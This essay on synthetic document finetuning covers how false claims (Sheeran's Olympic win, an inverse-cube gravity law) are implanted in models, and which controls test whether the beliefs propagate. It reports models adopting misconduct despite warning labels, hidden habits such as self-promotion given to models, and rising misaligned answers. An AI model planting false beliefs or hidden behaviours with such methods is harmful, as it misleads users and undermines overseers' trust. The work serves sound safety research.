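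Harry Mayne and colleagues studied how models can come to believe a claim even when their training documents say it is false, and in 2026 named this effect Negation Neglect. According to *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), one test claim was that Ed Sheeran had won at the Olympics. They used about 10,000 documents, including online arguments over whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Strongly worded notices before and after each document stated that none of it had happened, but models trained on the documents still came to believe that Sheeran had won. The effect extends to behaviour, since a model trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct almost as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

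Penman, an independent researcher, repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, and measured how often its answers treated the planted claim as false. They did so 22% of the time for the Sheeran story and 1% of the time for 24 invented novelists, whether or not the documents carried warnings. Averaged over several sets of documents, models trained with the warnings flagged the claims as fictional about 9% of the time. The novelists are the clearer case because a model can learn that they are fictional only from the warnings, whereas it can reject Sheeran's victory because it already knows he is a singer.

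The training loss may help explain this. A document about Sheeran's race contains hundreds of words that become easier to predict if the model treats the victory as real, and only a few, at the start and end, that warn it is false. A model could learn to predict the whole document and still answer later questions in line with the warnings. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found that such a solution exists but is unstable, so further training moves the model away from it. Penman conjectures that the small share of tokens in the warnings may be part of the explanation.

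One kind of instruction did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the trained models answered questions truthfully. The researchers suspect that the training changed how the models play a role but not how they ordinarily answer. A similar instruction at the top of documents was less effective, so the conversational format seems to matter.

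Penman's own remedy works on the training process instead of the text. At each step of training, the algorithm computes a gradient, which specifies how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Penman's module, called Goggles, adds its own correction to the gradient before the adapter changes. To build the module, Penman first has the original model answer questions with a prompt explaining which claims are fictional. He then trains a new adapter on the documents through Goggles and compares its answers, given without any such prompt, with the earlier ones. The quantity to reduce is

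KL(claims) + KL(unrelated questions),

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term teaches Goggles to make the adapter treat planted claims as fiction, and the second discourages changes to everything else. After this, Penman freezes the module and uses it on documents it has never processed.

According to Penman's summary, models trained through Goggles flagged the planted claims as fictional about 91% of the time, although the documents carried no warnings. That figure is slightly too high, since the scores for the four sets of test documents range from 76% to 94% and average 88%. The models lost no measurable general knowledge. Penman has tried the method only on adapters for one small model, and building the module took 12 hours on 16 high-end processors. Goggles also stops working if the later training uses a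 lower learning rate (smaller steps) than it was built for.

### Side effects on other beliefs

SDF can also change beliefs that have nothing to do with A. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used SDF to give models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves, and then asked the models whether various people and companies were real. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before SDF and a 55% chance after. The authors call this "reality drift" and suspect that SDF interferes with what the model learned in post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant.

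Their solution, which they call grafting, is to train the adapter on the pretrained model and then add it to the finished one. If θ stands for all of a model's weights and Δ for the change that SDF makes to the pretrained version, the grafted model is

θ_post + Δ = θ_pre + Δ + (θ_post − θ_pre).

Grafting first trains the pretrained model on the documents, then applies the same changes that post-training made to the original model. This imitates a model trained on the documents early on, without repeating post-training. After grafting, the model assigned a 25% probability to Harry Potter being real, which is still far too high but less than half the earlier figure.

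In a separate test on Qwen3-14B with five of Mayne and colleagues' false claims, grafting implanted the claims somewhat less strongly than ordinary SDF (82 out of 100, compared with 93), but it avoided 73% of the reality drift on made-up entities and 94% of the loss in general ability. In the experiments on hidden habits, adding the masked tag to ordinary SDF also helped, lowering the average probability that Qwen3-14B gave to made-up entities being real from about 59% to 28%.

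Reality drift could mislead someone studying propagation. A model that has become more likely to treat made-up things as real might accept B for that reason alone, without relying on A.

### How B gets into the training text

A more direct problem is that the documents may state B. Slocum and colleagues write their universe contexts to include both evidence for A and potential implications of A. Specifying these implications keeps the documents consistent, but any implication in the context is likely to appear in the training text, where the model can learn it as a separate fact.

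Several of the false claims include their own consequences. One is that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing protections for abortion rights, which triggered a ban on abortion after six weeks. Another is that the bedrock under Antarctica rises unusually fast once the ice has gone, which would reduce the rise in sea level from 58 metres to 38. If a trained model gives one of these consequences when asked about abortion law in Kansas or future sea levels, the answer doesn't show whether the model inferred it or remembered it.

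The Fibonacci example shows how easily this can affect a test. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to improve a high-frequency trading program, it proposed building in the invented theory of how traders behave. The universe context already described high-frequency trading firms building the theory into their programs, and a Swiss hedge fund improving its predictions by doing so. The model may have worked out that the theory would be useful, or it may have repeated what was in its training documents.

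B can still appear in the documents even if it is left out of the context. The model that writes them has been trained on a great deal of information about the world and is instructed to describe one where A is true, so it may infer B itself. A physics textbook written for a world with cubic gravity could easily include a worked example in which doubling the distance cuts the force to one eighth. If only 5% of 40,000 documents contained such an example, B would appear in 2,000 of them, which is about the number at which belief in a premise can start to appear. Removing these passages requires a separate search through the finished text. Because of Negation Neglect, that search would also have to find documents that mention B only to deny it.

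## Controls for a test in which A and B both start false

Leakage, reality drift and several other processes could lead a model to accept B without inferring it from A. Researchers can test for most of them by adding a control, which is an extra measurement or training run that would come out differently if the rival explanation were right.

### Why both claims have to start false

What a test can show depends on what the model accepts before training.

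| | Model rejects B at the start | Model accepts B at the start |
|---|---|---|
| **Model rejects A at the start** | Training can change A, and any later acceptance of B is new | The model would probably accept B afterwards even if A had no effect on it |
| **Model accepts A at the start** | Training has nothing to change, and the model has already failed to connect A with B | Training has nothing to change, and there is no new acceptance of B to look for |

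A test can show propagation from A to B only if both start false. For example, an inverse cube law of gravity implies that gravity gets weaker with distance, but so does Newton's inverse square law. A model that says gravity gets weaker with distance after training on the cube law has probably just kept its old view.

The bottom row is easy to overlook, but it matters because a model may accept a false claim even before training. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small study of two Llama models, used the claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. Before training, the larger model's activations already indicated a probability of 0.85 for this claim. Training raised that by only 0.09, too little to have much effect on anything that follows from the claim.

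One remedy is to test the claims on the original model before training it on the false premise. Sutradhar and Roger took 300 claims from each of two public datasets, kept only those that the original model rejected, and then chose 25 from each set that were clearly false and well formed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues began with 20 recent news events and kept the 12 for which their model strongly preferred the true outcome. A test of propagation needs a similar filter for B, to confirm that the original model rejects it.

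However, requiring B to start false makes a negative result harder to interpret. A model that rejects B has usually been trained on evidence against it, and that training still favours the textbook answer of "one quarter" after the model has learned the cube law. If the model keeps giving the old answer, it may have failed to make the inference, or the inference may have had an effect too weak to displace such a familiar answer.

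Varying how familiar the true answer is can help separate these possibilities. At seven times the distance, gravity drops to 1/49 of its strength under Newton's law and would drop to 1/343 under an inverse-cube law. A competent model rejects both "one eighth" and "1/343" before training, but few textbooks work through the sevenfold case. If the trained model answers "1/343" for that case but still answers "one quarter" when the distance doubles, its familiarity with "one quarter" is probably preventing it from answering "one eighth".

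Another option is to use a B that the model neither believes nor disbelieves at the start. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about invented people, such as where they live, and tested whether the models inferred what languages those people speak. Nothing in a model's earlier training contradicts a claim about someone who doesn't exist. This comparison is useful, but it tests whether a model can extend its knowledge, and a model that does this well may still fail when it has to give up an old answer.

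### Measuring A, B and the link

Researchers should measure A and B before training with the same questions they will use afterwards. Otherwise, a difference in wording could look like a change of belief. They should also count the questions the model doesn't answer. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the trained model about 20%. They calculated belief rates only from the answers the models gave, so the rates before and after training cover different sets of answers. A model that has only become more willing to answer could appear to have changed its beliefs. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the shares of true, false and missing answers separately.

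The link between A and B is harder to measure because A starts false. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a model that gives A a probability of 0.05 must give this conditional at least 0.95, whatever B is. The relevant measure for the test is P(B|A), the model's confidence in B when it supposes that A is true.

To measure P(B|A), researchers can state A in the prompt before the model is trained on A, and then ask about B. If the model answers "one eighth", it can infer B from A, so ignorance of the link can't explain a later failure. If it can't infer B, the pair is unsuitable for testing propagation. The model may answer without believing A, but P(B|A) only requires it to suppose A.

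The questions should not mention A. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the prompt contains the false claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python in 2015. The user then asks how much older or younger Python is than Facebook, "based on this account", which tells the model to reason from the premise. A test of propagation should ask only about the difference in age, so that a model trained to believe the premise has to recall it unaided.

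Measuring the link again after training is also worthwhile, because a model might lose it during training. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that one of the models they trained with SDF at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trailed off into random tokens or document-like text in 2% to 10% of its responses. In a later discussion, they also reported that some of their trained models did worse on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following. A model that has become worse at arithmetic may fail to answer "one eighth" even though it fully accepts the cube law.

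### Searching the training text for B

The search of the training text should cover paraphrases of B as well as its exact words, since a document might say that the force becomes "eight times weaker" or falls "to 12.5%". It should also cover statements such as "tripling the distance cuts the force to 1/27", which teach the same method with a different number. Passages that explain how to get from the cube law to the new forces matter too, because they would teach the link that the model is supposed to already have before this training.

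Sutradhar and Roger check for overlap by turning each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They accept a test claim only if its cosine similarity to every training claim is at most 0.85, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. This catches paraphrases of whole claims, but B could still appear in the middle of a long document about A. Researchers testing propagation would have to compare B with each passage, perhaps using a second language model to judge borderline cases. They could check the search by planting a few disguised statements of B and counting how many it finds.

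Some SDF recipes deliberately put B into the text. Højmark and Scheurer found that their models could recall an implanted claim when asked directly but often didn't act on it in later tasks. One remedy was to write documents closer to those tasks. For example, if the task is to revise a program, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming may have no effect, but one saying that compliance requires a particular error-handling structure in that kind of program gives a stronger cue. They also put the test prompts at the start of the training documents, which improved recall more than anything else they tried but made some models much worse as chat assistants. These are reasonable ways to make a model act on a claim, but the resulting behaviour is no longer evidence that the model worked out the consequence itself.

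### Comparing B with similar claims

Training on A can make the words in B more likely, even if B appears nowhere in the training text. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect priming. The researchers wrote 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords and trained models on one text at a time. One text about hurricanes ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After 20 to 40 training steps that included this text, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

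They measured priming by how much training multiplied the probability of the keyword, averaged over prompts on the same theme:

priming = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt).

Priming was much weaker when the prompts were about another theme, such as countries or jobs. It was also very weak for keywords that the model had given a probability above about one in a thousand in their original context, and much stronger for less expected ones. This is a problem for tests with a false A, because false premises tend to be surprising. An earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), describes the same effect with a number. After researchers taught a model that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, it also used "79" for how fast mammals run and how far they travel.

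A matched claim, B′, can show how much of the change in the model's acceptance of B comes from priming. B′ should be on the same topic as B and use similar words, but it should not follow from A. Before training, the model should reject it about as firmly as B. In the gravity example, B′ could be that doubling one mass makes the force eight times as strong. Under both the cube law and Newton's law, doubling a mass only doubles the force. A model that has picked up a tendency to mention cubes and eights when asked about gravity will become more likely to accept both B and B′, but one that reasons from the cube law will accept only B.

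Researchers can easily choose a B′ that seems independent of A but isn't quite. Suppose A is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and B′ is that doubling the distance between two electric charges cuts the force between them to one eighth. Physicists connect the inverse square form of both laws with the three dimensions of space, so someone who accepted A would have some reason to doubt the inverse square law for charges. Researchers can test for this by putting A in the untrained model's prompt and checking whether its confidence in B′ changes.

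Asking about the negation of B deals with another possibility, which is that training has made the model more inclined to say yes. Such a model might agree that doubling the distance cuts the force to one eighth and also agree that it doesn't. For a coherent believer, the two probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in one is matched by a decrease in the other. If a habit of agreeing raises both by the same amount, half the difference removes it:

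corrected change in B = [change in P(B) − change in P(not B)] / 2.

Suppose that agreement with B rises by 0.20 and agreement with its negation rises by 0.14. The corrected change is only 0.03.

Models can also fail on negations because they repeat a word from A. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, studied models after knowledge edits, including one that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. When asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still answered "Syria". They also tended to give his language as "Syria" rather than "Arabic", the answer that follows from the edit. Asking for an answer in the model's own words, as well as a yes or no, therefore helps show whether the model states B or merely repeats a word from A.

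### Training on a different premise

Researchers can ask the same trained model about B′ and the negation. They can also train a second model on a premise A′ that resembles A but does not imply B. If the second model also comes to accept B, both models probably accepted it because of something their training texts share, such as the topic or a conflict with standard physics.

A good choice for A′ here would be that gravity depends on the cubes of the masses:

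F = Gm₁³m₂³/r².

One control is to train a second model on a different false law, A′, in which gravity is proportional to the cube of each mass but still falls with the square of the distance. The documents would mention gravity, cubes and Newton about as often as those for A, the inverse-cube law, and would be just as wrong. A implies that doubling the distance cuts the force to one eighth (B), while A′ implies that doubling one of the masses makes the force eight times as strong (B′). Each law contradicts the other's consequence. If the two models infer what follows from their premises, each should accept the consequence of its own law and reject the other. A general readiness to give strange answers about gravity would make both models more likely to accept both.

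### Training on neutral text

Further training can change a model even when the text has nothing to do with A. To measure this, researchers can train another copy of the model on the same amount of neutral text and ask it about B. Evidence suggests these general changes are large enough to matter.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines them with a truth probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The probe calculates

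p = σ(w · a), with w = μ_true − μ_false.

Here a is the list of activations for the statement, and μ_true and μ_false are the average activations for known true and known false statements. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the probe rates the statement as more likely to be true. The study applied the probe to 40 simple statements, such as the true claim that the Great Wall is in China and the false claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The results for the Llama model with eight billion weights are below, with small differences due to rounding.

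| Training text | Average for true statements | Average for false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False advice on baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| A new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics whose results depend on location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Conversations about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
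| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three sets of false documents narrowed the gap, and it remained narrower when the author trained a new probe on the altered model. The two sets of conversations left the gap about the same. But ordinary mathematics problems, which assert nothing false, narrowed it more than the false cake advice did, so the change of subject or style may explain some of the effect. Neutral text should therefore match the false documents as closely as possible in subject and style. If travel bookings had been the only control, falsehood would have looked like the whole cause.

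When B starts false, it matters whether the gap narrowed because scores for true statements fell or because scores for false ones rose. In the larger model, nearly all of the change came from true statements, and the average for false ones stayed below 0.05, so a shift like this would do little to make the model accept B. In a smaller model with three billion weights, the scores for true statements hardly changed, while the average for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. In that model, B could gain some acceptance just because false statements in general did.

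Sutradhar and Roger found a much larger effect for invented things. Using a question that Nutter and colleagues devised, they asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional. They paired each of 24 invented names with something real of the same type, so that the made-up mineral "orrenite" went with olivine, for instance. Their measure, which they call reality separation, is

average P(real) for real things − average P(real) for invented things.

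The original model scored 0.938, while 25 models, each trained by SDF on a single false claim, averaged 0.620. The score fell because the trained models gave invented things a higher probability of being real, 0.343 compared with 0.008 for the original model. The average for real things rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963. Separation fell much less for well-known fictional things such as Hogwarts, from 0.992 to 0.925.

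This matters most if B is about something the model hasn't encountered before, such as a treaty or drug. The same training is less of a risk to claims about familiar subjects, such as Noah Lyles or the force of gravity. Ordinary ability tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the models' scores on three of them stayed about the same. However, Sutradhar and Roger compared the SDF models with the original model and with models trained by their own method, not with models trained on true documents, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the documents being false.

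Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote pairs of datasets that differ only in whether they state the true or the false version of a fact. Models trained on the true versions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about as often as the original model did, while models trained on the false versions gave them more often. In a separate experiment with wrong answers to mathematics problems, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst. False training text can therefore change a model's behavior on topics unrelated to the claim. The effect is probably weaker with SDF. For 11 of the 12 facts, describing a world where the false claim was true produced less misalignment than instructing the model to assert it.

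These results suggest that the best neutral text is a set of documents about true claims, produced in the same way as the false ones. When Slocum and colleagues looked for differences between the activations for implanted claims and those for ordinary knowledge, they used such documents to implant 20 true claims alongside 20 false ones, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that a claim came from machine-written text. The match is still imperfect, because their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and documents about true claims may contain fewer such words because the claims are less surprising.

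### Training on B

A model may fail to accept B because B is hard to implant by any method. Training a separate copy directly on documents that assert B gives a ceiling for P(B). If 40,000 such documents raise P(B) only to 0.30, then a model trained on A that reaches 0.25 is close to the limit of what SDF can achieve, and its low P(B) shouldn't be called a failure of inference. A low ceiling may also mean that the questions are poor at detecting belief in B. If direct training easily raises P(B) to 0.95, neither explanation can account for a low P(B) in the model trained on A.

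Once that copy exists, researchers can also ask it about A. This helps to separate inference from association, because entailment often runs in only one direction. If Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres, then Noah Lyles did not, but Lyles could have lost to any of the other runners. By Bayes' rule, when A entails B,

P(A|B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the claim that Sheeran won and 0.02 to the claim that Lyles lost. Since Sheeran's victory implies Lyles's defeat, learning that Lyles lost should raise the probability that Sheeran won only to 0.005 (0.0001/0.02). If training the model on Lyles's defeat makes it say that Sheeran won, it has probably associated the two claims without distinguishing which follows from which.

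Huang and colleagues show that models readily form such associations. They divided invented people into five groups and gave each group its own pair of facts, such as a city and a language. The training text stated both facts for 20% of the people and only the first fact for everyone else. They then tested whether the model could supply the missing fact. In one version, the pairs were realistic, so people in Paris spoke French. Other versions paired cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, or sports with kinds of music.

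Each model's score was the average rank of the intended answer among ten candidates, where 0 means that it always came first. A model that ranked the five languages first but in random order would score about 2. Llama-3-8B scored 0.00 for the realistic pairs, 1.18 for the wrong languages and 0.63 for sports and music, so it had also learned the arbitrary pairings, though less well. Results varied between models. Qwen-2-7B scored 4.55 on the wrong languages, no better than ranking all ten candidates at random. Models could learn a pairing from as few as four complete examples per group.

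The training text in that experiment showed both halves of each pairing for some of the people. A careful test of propagation would avoid this, but a large set of documents about one imagined world could accidentally do something similar if it often mentions A alongside ideas close to B. The model might then connect A with B because of those documents rather than because of anything it had learned earlier.

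The reversed test has two limits. It doesn't work for the gravity example, because almost no law other than the cube law would make the force drop to one eighth at twice the distance, so a coherent model that learned this figure should become much more confident in the cube law. Associations can also run in only one direction. Huang and colleagues mention earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models that learn a fact stated one way round fail to recall it the other way round. An effect in both directions is good evidence of association, but an effect only from A to B is therefore weaker evidence of inference than it appears.

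### Answers with and without written reasoning

Asking each question twice, once with written reasoning and once without, helps show why a model fails to accept B. If the model accepts B only when it can write out the steps, it can use A and its link to B but has not changed its stored view of B. If it fails both times, lack of room to reason is a less likely explanation.

The written steps can also show where an answer came from. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's transcripts, the prompt states that Apple was founded in 1995, and the question is how old the company is. The model writes down the false year, subtracts it from 2023, its guess at the current year, and answers 28. If a model trained on the premise works out the consequence when asked, it should go through similar steps. A model that presents "one eighth" as a familiar textbook figure, without mentioning the cube law, may have learned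 the figure from its training documents.

A model's stated reasoning should be treated with some caution because, as Sutradhar and Roger point out, it may differ from the process that produced the answer. Written reasoning also gives the model more opportunities to mention A, and once it does, the test resembles one with A in the prompt. Researchers should report the two sets of answers separately, since an average would hide the difference they are looking for.

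### Many pairs of claims

We can't learn much about models in general from a single pair, such as the cube law and "one eighth". Premises differ in plausibility, consequences differ in how familiar their true alternatives are, and any one pair may be unusual. Asking about the same pair in 50 ways gives a better estimate for that pair, but not 50 independent tests of propagation.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the difference. If researchers ask m questions about each of n pairs, and answers about the same pair have a correlation of ρ, the results carry about as much information as

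nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 10 pairs, 50 questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the 500 answers are worth about 32. Asking more and more questions about the same 10 pairs would never get this figure above 33, whereas using 20 pairs would double it.

The statistical unit should be the pair, and each pair should have its own premise, because several consequences of one premise usually share a training run, and anything odd about that run affects all of them. The Llama study combines 360 statements in its analysis of how initial beliefs affect later changes, but they come from only three premises and two models. If a coin flip decided the direction of change for each premise, all three would agree a quarter of the time, while 10 premises would all agree about 0.2% of the time. Slocum and colleagues do better on this point, using 24 false claims and showing how much the results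 vary between claims.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. They show how one could combine several of these measurements into a single estimate of propagation.

Before training, a model gives A a probability of 0.05. With A in the prompt, it gives B a probability of 0.90, and when told that A is false it gives B 0.05. By the general rule for probable consequences, a coherent model should start with

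P(B) = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.09.

Suppose that the model does start there. Training then raises P(A) to 0.90, and if the two conditional probabilities stay the same, P(B) should become

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.82.

The expected change is therefore about 0.72 before rounding. In fact, P(B) reaches only 0.35, an increase of about 0.26. The matched claim B′, which doesn't follow from A, rises by 0.10 over the same period. Subtracting this leaves 0.16 that priming and other general effects don't explain, so the propagation score is

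score = (change in B − change in B′) / expected change in B ≈ 0.16 / 0.72 ≈ 0.22.

About 22% of the expected change is propagation. Without B′, the figure would have been about 36%.

The score assumes that training on A does not change the conditional probabilities. If training had weakened the link between A and B, so that P(B|A) fell from 0.90 to 0.60, a coherent P(B) after training would be about 0.55 and the score would rise to about 35%. Researchers should therefore measure the link before and after training. They may still have to decide whether a weaker link is a reasonable response to a strange premise or a sign of damage.

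Another assumption is that B would have risen by the same amount as B′ if A had not implied it. This is plausible only if the two claims start at similar probabilities. An increase of 0.10 is a bigger change for a claim that starts at 0.09 than for one that starts at 0.40. Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), reflect this difference, because the same step in probability is larger on that scale near 0 than near 0.5. If B′ starts at the same level as B, the score in log odds is again about 22%. If B′ instead goes from 0.40 to 0.50, the score is 33%, although B′ still rises by 0.10.

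The calculation also treats the remaining 0.16 as inference, which is correct only if the other controls have ruled out leakage, a habit of saying yes, and mere association. Researchers should look at the individual answers as well as the average, because a P(B) of 0.35 could mean that the model is unsure every time, or that it firmly accepts B for some wordings of the question and rejects it for others.

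For some pairs, the expected change is close to zero, either because A barely affects B or because training barely changed A. Dividing by it can produce a huge score from a trivial difference. When combining pairs, dividing the sum of the corrected changes in B by the sum of the expected changes is safer than averaging the individual scores.

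## Whether probable consequences follow, in reasoning and in action

A model can accept a false premise and reject one of its probable consequences without contradicting itself, so a test has to look for a tendency across many answers. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, each implanted in its own copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Nine of the claims were egregious, and each of the other three plausibility classes had five. The researchers gave the models three kinds of problem in which the claim should matter but isn't asked about directly.

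| Test | Example for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F | Example for the claim that traders unconsciously follow Fibonacci ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task: do a piece of work that the claim affects | Write the code for a smart oven | Improve a high-frequency trading program |
| Causal implication: answer a question about something that the claim affects | Describe the safety rules on temperature in a commercial bakery's kitchen | Advise whether finance students should take more courses in psychology and neuroscience |
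| Fermi estimate: roughly calculate a quantity that the claim affects | Estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget | Estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance |

For comparison, the same problems were given to the original model, a model with the claim in its system prompt, and a model edited with AlphaEdit. In the downstream tasks, the SDF models used the implanted claims at a high rate, except for the egregious ones. They also used the implanted claims in the two kinds of reasoning problem. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The results for claims about events after the knowledge cutoff provide little evidence about the effect of training, because the original model already scored high on them.

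Some of the effects were quite far removed from the false premise. Training on the inverse cube law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. It makes sense for the law to affect these estimates, since planets would have no stable orbits under it.

Putting the claim in the system prompt worked about as well as SDF on these tests, even though the prompted models readily abandoned the claims when challenged. A high score therefore requires only that the model have the claim available and apply it, not that it hold the kind of belief SDF aims for.

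### What the judge counted as a success

The language model Claude Sonnet 4 graded each answer by comparing it with descriptions of the true and false versions of the facts. The researchers left out any answer that the model could not assign to either.

The grading instructions for Fermi estimates let the judge count an answer as false only if it contained specific evidence of the implanted claim, such as a particular false number or institution. An estimate that only moved in the expected direction did not count. This rule prevents the judge from crediting a model for a high maintenance budget that it reached for an unrelated reason. But a model that silently raised its budget because of hotter ovens would also get no credit, while a model that mentioned 450°F and then gave the usual budget probably would. The test therefore measures whether the model brings up the implanted claim and treats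 it as fact, which is a step towards accepting its consequences but not the same as accepting them.

When estimating tuition revenue, the SDF model cited the invented research on Fibonacci ratios as a cause of growing demand for the programmes and arrived at $66 million a year. The prompted model also cited the theory but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the edited model, which didn't mention it. One answer from each model isn't enough to show a trend, but the prompted model evidently could mention the premise without changing its estimate much.

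Even with the web pages and the masked tag, Slocum and colleagues' final models brought up the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did, which could account for part of a high score. The judge's instructions for downstream tasks partly address this problem, because they require specific and accurate details that the model could not have picked up from the task. But they don't distinguish a model that needs those details for its answer from one that would have mentioned them anyway.

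Leaving out unclear answers can also make a rate look higher than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 answers clearly use the false claim, 5 clearly use the true one and 65 fit both. The rate is 86% without the unclear answers and 30% with them. This could matter a good deal for downstream tasks, where the judge was told to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt. For causal implications, an answer that didn't mention the false claim normally counted as true, which lowers the rate. The scores on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

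Many of the questions have no answer that can serve as B, which must be a false claim that the model rejects before training. For example, a professor might reasonably recommend psychology courses to finance students whether or not traders follow Fibonacci ratios. The SDF model and the prompted model both recommended the courses and cited the invented research, while the edited model set out both sides and suggested a balance. The first two models clearly used A in their arguments, but their recommendation still can't serve as B.

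### Whether varied documents teach inference

Slocum and colleagues compared varied documents with paraphrases of the universe context as part of a larger experiment. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts from which Claude generated them. This ranged from a single prompt, which produced the paraphrases, to a large number of prompts, which produced documents of many types on many subjects.

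More varied documents greatly improved performance on the tests of wider use but barely changed direct answers. The researchers conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the claim broadly into its existing knowledge. A smaller experiment also suggests that wider use is more fragile than direct answers. When the researchers trained the models on the tag at the start of each document instead of masking it, scores for causal implications were among those that fell most.

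Integration is a reasonable explanation, but varied documents also cover more of the tested subjects. A set of documents about cakes at 450°F might include an oven manufacturer's manual, a safety leaflet for bakery staff and an article on the cost of replacing ovens. A model trained on them could answer all three example questions about cakes from memorized text.

A rough calculation shows that this could produce the same pattern without any inference. Suppose that one document idea in a thousand deals with the subject of a given test question. If k prompts each produce a different idea, the chance that at least one of them covers the question is

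1 − 0.999ᵏ.

The chance that any of the documents cover a question's subject is about 1% with 10 prompts, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. The average number of documents about the question's subject is 40 in every case, since the total stays at 40,000. But with 10 prompts, one question in a hundred has 4,000 relevant documents and the rest have none, while with 5,000 prompts nearly every question has a few dozen. Average scores would therefore rise with the number of prompts even if the models only repeated what the documents said. Forty documents are far fewer than the 2,000 or so at which belief in a new premise starts to appear, but a claim that fits a premise the model is already learning may need fewer.

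A third possibility, between inference and leakage, is that varied documents teach a model to recall A in more situations. A model that has learned the cake claim only from paraphrases of one description may recall it when someone mentions cakes, but not when someone mentions ovens or fire safety. Once the model recalls the claim, it can use ordinary reasoning to work out what follows from it. Højmark and Scheurer's experience fits this explanation, since their models had often learned an implanted claim but failed to act on it until the documents resembled the task. Their experience also fits leakage, because documents that resemble the task are more likely to contain the answer.

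Researchers could separate these explanations by removing every document about one subject, such as commercial bakeries, and testing the model on that subject. If variety in the remaining documents still helped, leakage could not explain the benefit. They could also mention A in the question to distinguish better recall from better inference. A model that had difficulty only with recall should then do well however varied its documents were.

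Models trained only on English documents gave the implanted answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, so they had learned more than English sentences. But the questions were about A itself, and a model can translate a claim without working out what follows from it.

### Related beliefs in two smaller models

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* comes closer to measuring B directly. It uses the truth probe to score individual statements before and after implanting the false claims about cakes, a dwarf planet and mathematics that depends on location. The two Llama models, which have three and eight billion weights, are called 3B and 8B here.

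For each claim, a language model wrote 20 related statements that the claim should make more likely without guaranteeing them. If astronomers discovered a dwarf planet, for example, schools are somewhat more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The author removed statements that only restated the claim, then added the negation of each remaining statement and 20 unrelated statements for comparison. The probe was trained to separate true from false using simple statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On the 8B model, probes trained this way were right about 94% of the time on statements about other subjects.

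The table gives the average score before training, with the change in brackets. The last column uses the negations to correct for a tendency to say yes, as described earlier.

| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 (+0.53) | 0.48 (+0.27) | 0.40 (−0.06) | +0.17 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 (+0.38) | 0.47 (−0.02) | 0.40 (−0.05) | +0.02 |
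| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 (+0.05) | 0.82 (+0.05) | 0.38 (0.00) | +0.03 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 (+0.09) | 0.68 (−0.06) | 0.29 (−0.03) | −0.02 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 (+0.21) | 0.64 (+0.10) | 0.59 (−0.22) | +0.16 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 (+0.54) | 0.44 (+0.16) | 0.54 (−0.26) | +0.21 |

Training raised the implanted claim's score in all six cases, but the scores of related statements did not always rise with it. After training on the cake documents, the related statements' scores rose by 0.27 in the 3B model and fell by 0.02 in the 8B model. Only training on the mathematics claim moved the scores of related statements and their negations in the expected directions in both models.

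For a coherent believer whose conditional probabilities stay the same, the change in B should be

change in P(B) = [P(B|A) − P(B|not A)] × change in P(A).

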